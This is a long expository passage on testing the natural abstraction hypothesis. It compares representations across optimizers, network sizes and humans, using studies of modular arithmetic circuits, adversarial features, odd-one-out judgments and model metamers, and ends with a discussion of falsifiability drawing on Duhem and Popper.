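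Evolution can also behave much like gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that evolving a network's weights by very small random mutations is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise. An evolutionary method for this test should therefore make large mutations or combine parts of different networks. For very small tasks, the experimenter can avoid local search by drawing weights at random and keeping the networks that fit the data.

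The networks also need to perform equally well, or a difference in performance could look like a difference between optimizers. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) controls for this well by stopping each run when it first reaches 72 percent accuracy on held-out examples. For each of 30 seeds, its four optimizers also start from the same weights and data. By contrast, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) trains one network by backpropagation with Adam and weight decay and another by a different learning rule with SGD and momentum, so a difference between them could come from the rule or from these settings.

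The similarity measure must not change when neurons are relabelled or representations are rotated. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) reports a cosine distance close to 1 between representations found by search and by SGD, but relabelling alone could produce that distance. Reporting both CKA and how well a linear readout transfers information between networks would be sensible, since the copying networks differ in CKA but not in readout transfer.

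Finally, the experimenter should repeat the test on a control task of similar size and difficulty whose data have no compact summary, such as learning random pairings of inputs and outputs. The table shows what each explanation predicts about agreement between networks.

| Cause of agreement | Two SGD runs | SGD and another local optimizer | SGD and a non-local method | Two SGD runs on the control task |
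|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference peculiar to SGD | High | Low | Low | High |
| A preference of all local search | High | High | Low | High |
| Structure in the world that local search favours | High | High | Low | Low |
| Structure in the world that every good solution uses | High | High | High | Low |

The third row is closest to Wentworth's version of the hypothesis. Without the control task, it would look the same as the second row, where the world's structure plays no part.

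Each optimizer also needs its own seed ceiling, because some give less repeatable results than others. *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025) trained simulated chemical networks by evolution and by gradient descent, and the two methods performed similarly. Five of the strongest links recurred across most of the gradient-trained solutions, while evolution behaved like a noisier search.

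The copying task is a useful trial run because theory already predicts the result. With noisy labels and no weight decay, long SGD runs should have a CKA close to 1 with one another, while randomly chosen zero-error solutions should score lower. If the results differ, the experimenter should fix the procedure before trying a harder task.

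## Separating partial learning from real disagreement

A network can learn the copying task completely, but most tasks have more to learn than any one network picks up. Two networks can therefore disagree because each has learned a different part of the task. An experimenter has to distinguish this partial learning from real disagreement.

### Too little room for every feature

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. If the features were active most of the time, a network kept only the most important ones. If they were rarely active, it packed several into the same numbers, which the researchers called superposition.

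For example, a network can represent two features that are never negative with the single number h = x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. A positive h represents the first feature and a negative h the second, so the network makes mistakes only when both are active. If the features are independent, this happens on a quarter of inputs when each is active half the time, but on only one input in 10,000 when each is active 1 percent of the time.

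Packing can make networks look different even if they have learned the same features. A network that stores six features in three numbers, two per number, can pair them in 15 ways. If two networks store the same six features, all independent and equally strong, but have no pair in common, their true CKA is only 0.5.

A network may also miss features because they are rare. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn separate skills roughly in order of how often they are needed in the data, starting with the most frequent. They tested this on small puzzles, some of which appeared much more often than others. Networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, generally starting with the common ones, and larger networks learned more of them.

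If language models learn this way, a small model might have the 1,000 most common skills and a larger one the 10,000 most common. The larger model would then have all the smaller one's skills, as long as each skill is about equally common in both models' training data. Because of superposition, though, a feature that seems to be missing from a small model may be present in a blurred form. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore found signs of strong superposition in several families of language models, whose loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to their width.

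### Stopping at a shortcut

A network can have ample capacity and still not learn an abstraction. Charlie Steiner (2022), in *Take 5*, calls this laziness. Once a network has learned one way to solve a problem, learning a second doesn't improve its score, so training doesn't push the network toward one. Researchers call this mechanism gradient starvation.

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. In an ordinary classifier, the learning signal from each photograph is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. At the start, p is about 0.5. Once the network has learned to look for grass and p has reached 0.99, the signal is 50 times weaker, so further training does little to teach it the shape of a cow. Adding photographs of cows on beaches would strengthen the signal again, because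 the network would get them wrong.

Steiner distinguishes abstractions that most agents would find useful from vital ones, without which they can't do certain tasks at all. Training always pushes networks strongly to learn the vital ones, and an experimenter can tell from the loss whether they have. But he suspects the vital ones are basic, such as "discrete object", and don't include "human values". He expects both people and networks to miss a sizeable fraction of the merely useful ones.

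Wentworth replied that his restriction to systems produced by local selection pressures puts natural abstractions somewhere between the two. This is only a partial answer, because gradient starvation happens during local search and can make the result depend on the starting weights. Two networks produced by local selection can therefore stop at different shortcuts and disagree. Wentworth could add that when a system has many different tasks, few shortcuts will work for all of them, which seems plausible and testable.

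Another defence builds ability into the definition of a natural concept. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* calls a concept natural to the extent that it is privileged by the inductive biases of most learning algorithms that can efficiently learn our universe. Under this definition, a lazy or very small network can't be a counterexample. As with general ability, the experimenter would have to measure efficiency without checking whether the network has the concept in question.

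Limited capacity and stopping at the first solution should produce different patterns in what networks learn. If networks with limited capacity learn skills in order of frequency, their skill sets will be nested, with the smaller inside the larger. If networks stop at the first solution they reach, whether their skill sets overlap will depend on the random seed.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

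Networks that do modular arithmetic are a good place to look for these traces, because mathematicians know every component that a solution could use. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small transformer solves modular addition with rotations. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and combines the angles for a and b into the angle for their sum. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

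Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

added up over the frequencies that the network uses. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 99.8 percent as much as the right one. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so using several widens the gap. There are 56 frequencies to choose from, because k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions.

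In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended this account to other groups. A group is a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them that meets a few conditions. One example is the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Each finite group has a fixed list of basic components, called irreducible representations, which represent each item as a matrix. For addition modulo 113, these are the 56 frequencies, plus a trivial one that carries no information.

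They trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks without attention) on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. They concluded that every network used the same general method, but that the choice of components varied from seed to seed. These are the frequencies they found for addition modulo 113:

| Seed | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 1, 4, 8, 11, 13, 16, 17, 22, 25, 32, 34, 44, 50 |
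| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 7, 14, 22, 24, 25, 30, 36, 41, 44, 48, 50 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 18, 28, 34, 37, 39, 45, 47, 52, 54, 55 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 3, 11, 22, 27, 29, 30, 34, 43, 53, 55 |

If two networks each pick five of the 56 frequencies at random, the probability that they share none is

(51 × 50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (56 × 55 × 54 × 53 × 52) ≈ 0.61.

Two networks that choose their frequencies at random would share exactly one about 33 percent of the time and two or more about 6 percent of the time. The real networks overlap about as much as random choice would predict. Only one of the six pairs of transformers shares a frequency (56), and random choice would produce about 1.2 such pairs on average. The six pairs of MLPs have 14 matches in total, where random choice would give about 16.

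An experimenter who counted shared frequencies would therefore report divergence, even though every network's frequencies come from the same discrete list. Using CKA would lead to the same conclusion, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of 113 numbers. If two networks have no frequency in common, the CKA between their circles is zero.

Any function of a number from 0 to 112 is a sum of waves at these 56 frequencies plus a constant, so the list has to stop at 56 whatever the networks learn, and its limited length isn't itself evidence for the subset claim here. However, between three and 15 frequencies account for at least 90 percent of the variation in how each network represents the input numbers, whereas an arbitrary code would spread over all 56. This is good evidence for discreteness, at least on a task with such a regular structure.

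The task's symmetry also helps explain the variation between seeds. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant, modulo 113, turns any nonzero frequency into any other without changing the rules of addition. Nothing in the task favours frequency 16 over frequency 43, so the choice between them is random.

The components for shuffling five cards are not interchangeable, and which ones networks learn is less random. Over 50 seeds, Chughtai and colleagues found that MLPs most often learned two of the six non-trivial components. The usual pair was a one-dimensional component that records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps and a particular four-dimensional component. No run learned the six-dimensional component. Performance alone doesn't explain these results, since the networks learned that four-dimensional component more often than another of the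 same size that performs better for a given total weight.

Limited capacity explains little of this variation. Varying the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons had no noticeable effect on which components the successful networks learned, and the transformers used fewer components than the MLPs despite having more parameters. Capacity did matter in some small networks. After solving the card task, they dropped the one-dimensional component, which made room for a larger one that generalised better.

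The networks seem to stop mostly because a few components are enough. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proved a theorem about how many frequencies a network needs. For 113 possible answers, it implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90 percent chance that every wrong answer scores at least a tenth below the right one. This looks like laziness in Steiner's sense, though networks may sometimes learn a little more than they need. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) found hints that networks trained only to give the answers in modular arithmetic also learn that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter.

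### One algorithm behind different circuits

Other researchers reported disagreements that went beyond the choice of frequencies. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two kinds of circuit for modular addition. A "clock" circuit adds the angles of the two numbers, while a "pizza" circuit averages their positions on the circle. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles and found a different method from the one Chughtai and colleagues had described. This method sorts the shuffles into cosets, equal-sized blocks that the group's structure defines.

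McCracken and colleagues argue that all of these circuits carry out one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. A number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number lies in both cosets. A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets, but a neuron tuned to one frequency responds most strongly to a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. The researchers call this set an approximate coset, and several frequencies together single out the answer.

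In a follow-up, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks. The first-layer representations of supposed clock and pizza networks were nearly indistinguishable. In both, the two numbers' positions on the circle were simply added:

(cos θ<sub>a</sub> + cos θ<sub>b</sub>, sin θ<sub>a</sub> + sin θ<sub>b</sub>).

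Networks that received the two numbers through separate inputs kept all four quantities: cos θ<sub>a</sub>, sin θ<sub>a</sub>, cos θ<sub>b</sub> and sin θ<sub>b</sub>. Adding these quantities gives the first representation, but no linear map can recover all four from the sums. The first kind of network therefore holds a linear summary of what the second holds. This fits the subset claim much better than two unrelated circuits would.

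### Does a higher level rescue the hypothesis or empty it?

Describing networks more abstractly can always produce agreement between them. At the highest level, every network that gives the right answers "does addition", which only restates that it is accurate. A shared algorithm is a real finding only if a network could be equally accurate without using it. That is true here, because a network could memorise the answers for all 12,769 pairs of numbers without using a small set of frequencies.

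McCracken and colleagues also make predictions that could have been wrong. Their theory implies that the number of frequencies a network learns should grow only logarithmically with the modulus, and it did across a wide range of moduli. For addition modulo 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn the corresponding frequencies. But one-layer MLPs that receive each number on its own input line, without a trainable embedding, learn every available frequency, and the researchers don't know why. Their definition of an approximate coset also puts almost no limit on how far the set extends. Most of the evidence for a common algorithm comes from the more specific finding that neurons follow waves of a single frequency.

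Tests that match a network to an algorithm also need a limit on the complexity of the map between them. Researchers often test a match by copying part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, then checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They obtained a perfect match for language models with random weights. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough. An experimenter should therefore fix the map's complexity in advance and report how well an untrained network matches the algorithm with the same map.

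Too narrow a description causes the opposite mistake. A 2024 study of modular multiplication reported that transformers used all frequencies, with no clear sparse structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyses the task with waves based on discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1. A network can look disordered because the researcher chose the wrong components. Researchers can fairly try another description after a failure, but they then need to test it on networks they haven't yet examined.

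Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare networks without choosing an algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a variant's representations are closer to its own original than to the other network. The score is near 1 if this check can't distinguish the two networks' variants and near 0 if it always can. To calibrate the score, they built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. All were at least 96 percent accurate, but the average score was 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So describing networks at a higher level doesn't necessarily make all successful ones look alike.

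The algorithm common to the arithmetic networks supports part of the hypothesis, the idea that different systems learn abstractions from a shared, discrete set. But the networks are evidence against the stronger claim that studying one network is enough to predict which of those abstractions the next will contain. This matters to anyone who hopes to locate a particular concept inside a new AI system.

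### The scale-up procedure

If two networks disagree because of partial learning, the disagreement should shrink as they learn more. A test could have five steps:

1. Match the networks' performance separately on common inputs, rare inputs and new tasks. Equal overall loss isn't enough, as the transformers trained on city distances showed.
2. Increase size, amount of data and training time one at a time, then all together. Train several seeds at each setting.
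3. Measure how much of the smaller network's features a simple readout can recover from the larger network, and the reverse. Repeat this with an untrained network of the larger size.
4. Plot the share of unmatched features against scale, next to the same curve for networks that differ only in seed.
5. Supply whatever the network may have lacked, such as more examples of a rare item or data in which the shortcut fails, and see whether it then learns the missing abstraction.

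A containment test needs its own chance baseline, because larger sets are more likely to include a smaller one by luck. A network that uses 15 of the 56 frequencies would include another network's three by chance 1.6 percent of the time, but one that uses 50 would do so 71 percent of the time. Containment can also fail when networks don't really disagree. None of the four transformers' sets in the table lies inside any of the MLPs' sets, although all the sets come from the same list. The experimenter should therefore compare the smaller network with several larger ones and check whether the components are interchangeable.

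The curve in step 4 matters more than any single score. Suppose the unmatched share is 40 percent at the smallest size and falls to 25, 17.5 and 13.75 percent as network size repeatedly quadruples. The distance from 10 percent halves at every step, so the curve is approaching 10 percent. If networks that differ only in seed also level off at 10 percent, the design isn't causing the remaining disagreement. If their curve instead falls to 2 percent, something other than capacity probably separates the two designs.

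The experimenter also has to choose the right measure of disagreement, because networks that learn the same algorithm can spread it across different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training on addition modulo 31 with a version that gives every neuron in a layer an equally strong learning signal. Both led to the same wave-based algorithm, but ordinary training concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 of 256 neurons, while the modified version used about 254. Training ten times longer didn't close this gap, and widening the layer to 2,048 neurons increased it, with ordinary training using 332 neurons and the modified version 2,046.

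The hypothesis doesn't predict how many neurons perform the same function, which is a detail of implementation, so the networks' growing disagreement on that count as they get larger isn't evidence against it. The two kinds of network also differed somewhat in how they used frequencies. With only the six strongest frequencies, the ordinary networks were 86 percent accurate and the modified ones 69 percent.

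### When limited capacity stops being an excuse

Limited capacity is no longer a good explanation for a missing abstraction once the networks perform equally well on inputs where that abstraction would help, and further increases in size, data and training time have stopped narrowing the gap between their abstractions. The experimenter should decide beforehand how many increases to allow, so that a defender of the hypothesis cannot keep asking for one more. For example, the limit could be three successive quadruplings that narrow the gap by no more than the variation between seeds. The experimenter should also check that the network has spare capacity by training it on an extra task and seeing whether it still does the original one as well as before.

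A defender can still object that even a network with spare capacity may not learn a second solution when the first one works. Step 5 addresses this objection. If the network learns the abstraction once the shortcut stops working, the learnability claim survives. If it finds another solution that works equally well without the abstraction, the abstraction wasn't necessary for the task, and calling it natural requires some other argument. If a network passes the separate test of general ability but fails at a task that needs the abstraction, that counts directly against the learnability claim.

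In an early comparison of language models, size doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, where the correct answer is "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. Pythia models of very different sizes appeared to use the same method, while models of similar size from different families usually didn't. Since the families also differ in training data and some design details, the next step would be to vary those while keeping size fixed.

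## Comparing what models learn with human concepts

Even if GPT-2 and Pythia used exactly the same features, that would not settle whether people use them too. Some agreement between networks has little to do with people. Chen and Bonner found that human brain activity was much worse at predicting the components shared by their untrained networks than those shared by their trained networks.

### Patterns that models share and people miss

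Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label. A change designed to fool one network often fools others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks learn patterns that help predict the label but are fragile and mean nothing to people. They called these patterns non-robust features.

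To test the idea, they altered each training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, just enough for a standard network to put it in a different category. They then relabelled the picture with that category. In one version, each category had a fixed replacement, so every dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled.

A new network trained on these pictures correctly classified 43.7 percent of ordinary photographs. Guessing would score 10 percent, and a network that relied on what people see would have scored close to zero, because it would have labeled the dogs as cats. When the replacement labels were random, accuracy was 63.3 percent.

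Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. This is good evidence that separately trained networks can share features that people don't use.

Non-robust features may not be general-purpose abstractions, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these features are useful under other training objectives. On one set of photographs, a supervised classifier trained only on non-robust features kept 65 percent of its usual accuracy, but a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures, kept only 14 percent. With robust features, the two models kept 88 and 86 percent. Non-robust features therefore look more like shortcuts for one kind of training, as a defender of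 the hypothesis would hope.

The boundary between human and non-human features is also blurred. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that adversarial changes to images influence human perception too. Some adversarial examples don't involve features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attributes these to blind spots in one network's weights. An experimenter should therefore count a pattern as shared only if other networks can learn from it.

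### Looking for a named concept

The most direct way to compare a model with people is to name a human concept and train a simple readout to find it, as researchers did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. This method finds only concepts that the experimenter thinks to name. In *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (2024), 19 machine-learning engineers looked at pictures of concepts that a network used to recognise zebras and were asked to pick the relevant ones, but most missed "running". If engineers miss a concept when shown it, they are unlikely to think of it unprompted.

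Probing can also make a match look better than it is. Suppose a network has a feature that is active for both animals and cages. In a test set with 300 animals, 10 empty cages and 690 other pictures, a readout based on this feature would identify animals with 99 percent accuracy. The experimenter would need many pictures of empty cages to discover that the network's concept isn't the human one.

### Picking the odd one out

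In another method, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two, so the experimenter doesn't have to name any concepts. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the public THINGS collection holds 4.7 million of these judgments, from 12,340 people, about pictures of 1,854 objects.

There are about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so the judgments cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers fill the gap by giving each object i a list of non-negative scores, x<sub>i</sub>, and choosing the scores that best predict the judgments. The probability that people will pair i with j and reject k is

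exp(x<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>) / [exp(x<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>) + exp(x<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>k</sub>) + exp(x<sub>j</sub> · x<sub>k</sub>)].

Each position in the list is a dimension, and most dimensions have an obvious meaning. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66, including "animal-related", "metallic or artificial" and "feminine (stereotypical)". Researchers can do the same for a network by treating the two pictures that produce the most similar activity as the pair.

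Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with VGG-16, an older image classifier. They obtained 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 between people and the network, and the best-matched dimensions correlated at 0.80. But the human dimensions mostly concerned what kind of thing an object is, while many more of the network's concerned its appearance. Even dimensions that looked alike differed in detail. For example, some animals scored low on the network's animal dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. People and the network also often made the same choice for different reasons, so agreement on choices can overstate agreement on concepts.

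In a larger comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dimensions that models share are the human ones. They extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. They then showed people the 64 pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. Raters found no clear meaning in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4 percent of the most shared. About 80 percent of the most shared dimensions reflected a kind of object or another concept, at least in part.

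This result favours the human-and-model claim, but the match with human judgments was weak. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42 percent of people's odd-one-out choices, and the other half predicted 37 percent. Guessing would get 33 percent. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the ceiling at about 68 percent, because people don't fully agree with one another. The shared half got about a quarter of the way from chance to that ceiling, and the other half about a tenth. The weak match may be partly because each half has only 25 dimensions.

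Human choices could also explain some of the pattern. The test pictures show everyday objects, with 12 pictures for each human category, and people built the models for tasks they find useful. Some of the networks had the same architecture and training pictures but were trained on different tasks. Among these, the networks trained to classify objects or scenes, the tasks closest to human categories, had the most widely shared dimensions.

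The odd-one-out task has biases of its own. It can't reveal a concept if the chosen objects don't differ on it. It also assumes that similarity is symmetric, which the psychologist Amos Tversky disputed in 1977. For example, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. The task doesn't measure direction, so it would miss a difference in asymmetry between people's judgments and a model's.

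### Why language models are a weak test

Language models match human judgments more closely. However, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* reported in 2023 that the models' feature lists and similarity judgments for the same 30 items did not cohere. Du and colleagues later got more favourable results. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5 and to Gemini Pro Vision, which also accepts images. The 66 dimensions from each model were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with the human ones.

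This is weak evidence for the human-and-model claim, because language models are trained to predict text that reflects human categories. Finding those categories inside a model shows mainly that training worked. Representing the dimension "feminine (stereotypical)", like representing the boundary between green and blue, helps a model predict what people write, whether or not that dimension is a natural way to divide up objects.

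Disagreements between models and people are a little more informative. Representations from LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model, fall short of the ceiling for predicting human choices and differ from people's on visual dimensions. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples where people match words by association, such as "cat" with "meow", while language models match them by type, such as "cat" with "rat". It describes these examples as too few for a firm conclusion.

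Neither difference weakens the hypothesis much. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that people acquire concepts both through their senses and from language alone, so a text-only model may have learned only the part that language conveys.

Some models are now unsuitable because they were trained directly to match human concepts. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* uses the 66 human dimensions to train models that handle both images and text. Such a model would match people even if none of its other training led it to human concepts.

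### Pictures that a model can't tell apart

A third method is to construct stimuli that a model treats as the same and see whether people do too. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjusted the pixels until the activity at a chosen layer almost matched the activity for a natural photograph. Every later layer then matched as well, so the network gave both pictures the same label. They called the new picture a model metamer.

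People sorted these metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. For ten standard vision networks, people recognized fewer metamers at each successive layer and were near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech networks whose metamers were sounds.

This counts against the idea that any one network's final categories are the human ones. It is much weaker evidence against a shared stock of concepts, because other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers too. Other networks generally recognised the same metamers that people did. Part of this correlation is expected, because metamers from early layers look much like the original photograph. But the correlation still suggests that most of the mismatch between networks and people comes from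 quirks of individual networks. Training networks to resist adversarial examples made their metamers more recognisable both to people and to other networks.

Passing the metamer test shows very little, because a network that copied its input unchanged would also pass. Its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. The test is also biased towards failure, because the search starts from noise and can end at pictures unlike anything in the world. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that an abstraction only has to work on things that exist. Feather and colleagues couldn't produce metamers for an individual person, so they couldn't rule out that people have similar quirks. They doubted it, because changes in training reduced the networks' quirks so much.

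### What a stronger test needs

A stronger test would start with networks trained without human words, labels or similarity judgments, ideally on recordings that people didn't select. The experimenter would extract the networks' concepts without naming any in advance, and keep those that recur in networks of different designs. The next step would be to find the closest human concept to each one and look for natural pictures that fit one but not the other, such as the empty cages.

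The comparison should run in both directions. The natural abstraction hypothesis allows that humans use only some of the natural abstractions, so it can still hold if people lack many of the concepts that networks share. But if capable networks lack many human concepts that would help them predict their surroundings, that counts against the hypothesis.

Defenders of the hypothesis don't expect models to learn every human concept. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth allows that some human concepts may miss the natural boundaries, and suggests that people who use words for such concepts would keep confusing one another. An experimenter can therefore check beforehand that people agree on how to apply each human concept in the test.

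### Teaching people a model's concept

Wentworth also argues from how quickly babies learn words. There are 2 to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> ways to sort million-bit pictures into apples and everything else, yet a baby needs only one or two examples to learn the word. Babies must therefore begin with strong expectations about which categories are likely. But those expectations could come from the structure of the human brain, which babies share with the adults who coined the word. A person quickly learning a network's concept would be better evidence, because people and networks have much less in common.

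The number of labeled examples limits how many concepts a learner can tell apart. Ten yes-or-no labels on randomly chosen pictures can distinguish at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, concepts, so a person who learns the right one from ten labels must have already treated it as one of a fairly small number of likely candidates.

If people can learn the networks' concepts from examples, this would support the learnability claim, but only if the concepts are new to them. If people already sort pictures that way, their success supports the human-and-model claim instead. The experimenter should test people before showing them any examples, and include new pictures on which the closest familiar concept gives the wrong answer. People should also learn matched made-up categories for comparison. Accuracy of 85 percent on the networks' concepts and 60 percent on the made-up ones would be evidence for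 the learnability claim, while 85 percent on both would show only that people are good at learning categories.

A single success shows only that one general system can learn one concept, so the experimenter should test many concepts drawn at random from those the networks share. The nearest existing attempt, in which chess grandmasters took lessons from AlphaZero, was small, with only four players.

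Failure would be harder to interpret. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss non-robust features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. The experimenter should therefore make the pattern visible, perhaps by increasing its contrast, and pay people for correct answers to motivate them. If people still couldn't learn the pattern after long practice, that would count against the claim.

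The choice of answer options can make a test misleading, as a dispute about adversarial images shows. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can anticipate how a machine will label these images, even ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell almost to chance under stricter controls, and that people had apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. In a learning test, the wrong answers should therefore share the right answer's colours and textures.

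## Deciding in advance which results count against the hypothesis

Suppose the learnability claim predicted that people could learn a pattern that a hundred networks share, but they still can't after months of practice. A defender might answer that the examples were poor, that the pattern is too detailed for a human brain, or that the experimenters extracted it wrongly from the networks. The result alone doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

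### Why one failed prediction refutes nothing

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem described what philosophers call the Duhem problem, using a dispute about light. Newton's theory treated light as a stream of particles and implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light travels slower in water. Duhem argued that this result condemned Newton's system as a whole without showing which part was wrong. Light might not be made of particles, or Newton might only have been wrong about how water acts on them.

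A prediction that two networks will agree on an item rests on at least four assumptions besides the natural abstraction hypothesis. Both networks' data must contain the item, both networks must have enough capacity to represent it, both must have trained long enough for it to be useful, and the measurement must be able to detect it. If the networks disagree, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. Even if each assumption is 76 percent likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only about one in three.

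Duhem thought that when a prediction fails, logic can't settle whether to give up the main hypothesis or a background assumption, and he left the choice to scientists' good sense. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that scientists often do solve the problem, by testing the background assumptions separately from the main hypothesis. To test an extraction method this way, an experimenter can build a simulated world with ten known quantities, train networks on it and count how many of the ten the method finds. If it finds nine, the experimenter has a rough estimate of how often the method misses something that is there.

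### Wording that can't fail

Good controls don't help if a claim is worded so that it fits every result. Summaries of the hypothesis often begin by saying that "there exist abstractions" which a wide variety of systems will use. Although a single example would prove this statement, no number of failures could refute it, because the next abstraction tested might be a natural one. Proponents therefore have to name the abstractions, or a procedure for finding them, before the test.

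A claim about "most" systems can be tested once "most" means a specific share of a specific list. Suppose it means at least half of the systems on a long list that both sides have accepted, and the experimenter picks ten systems from that list at random. If the claim is true, the chance that no more than one of the ten uses the abstraction is at most 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent.

"Approximately the same" needs a limit too. Duhem discusses a law of chemistry that says the proportions of the elements in different compounds are related by whole numbers. No measurement can refute this law as stated, because some pair of whole numbers will match any ratio as closely as one likes. A measured ratio of 1.414 is within 1 percent of 7 to 5, and within about 0.02 percent of 99 to 70. The law becomes testable if chemists limit how large the whole numbers can be. The discreteness claim has the same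 weakness, since a proponent could keep adding items to the stock until every abstraction was close to one of them. The experimenter has to fix both the number of items and how close an abstraction must be to an item to count as a match.

Harwood wrote an essay asking what would refute the hypothesis, and put the question to a commenter. The commenter answered that it would count against the hypothesis if different AI systems didn't converge in how they represent reality, but added that the hypothesis holds under restricted assumptions and that the question is how restricted. This is reasonable for an unfinished theory, but until somebody lists the assumptions, a defender can respond to any failure by restricting them further.

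### When a defence is fair

Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler explained it at once by feelings of inferiority, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour, whether a man drowned a child or died trying to save one. Einstein's theory was different because it predicted that the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars, which hardly anyone would otherwise have expected. If the photographs from the 1919 eclipse had shown no shift, the theory would have failed. Popper concluded that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from testing such a risky prediction, and that criteria of refutation "have to be laid down beforehand".

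Popper accepted some defences of a theory. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he allows an extra assumption if the theory rules out more with it than without it. He also lets scientists change their definitions openly, provided they then test the result as a new theory. Blaming an error for a single measurement that nobody can repeat is harmless. Refuting a theory takes a reproducible effect, not just a few stray observations.

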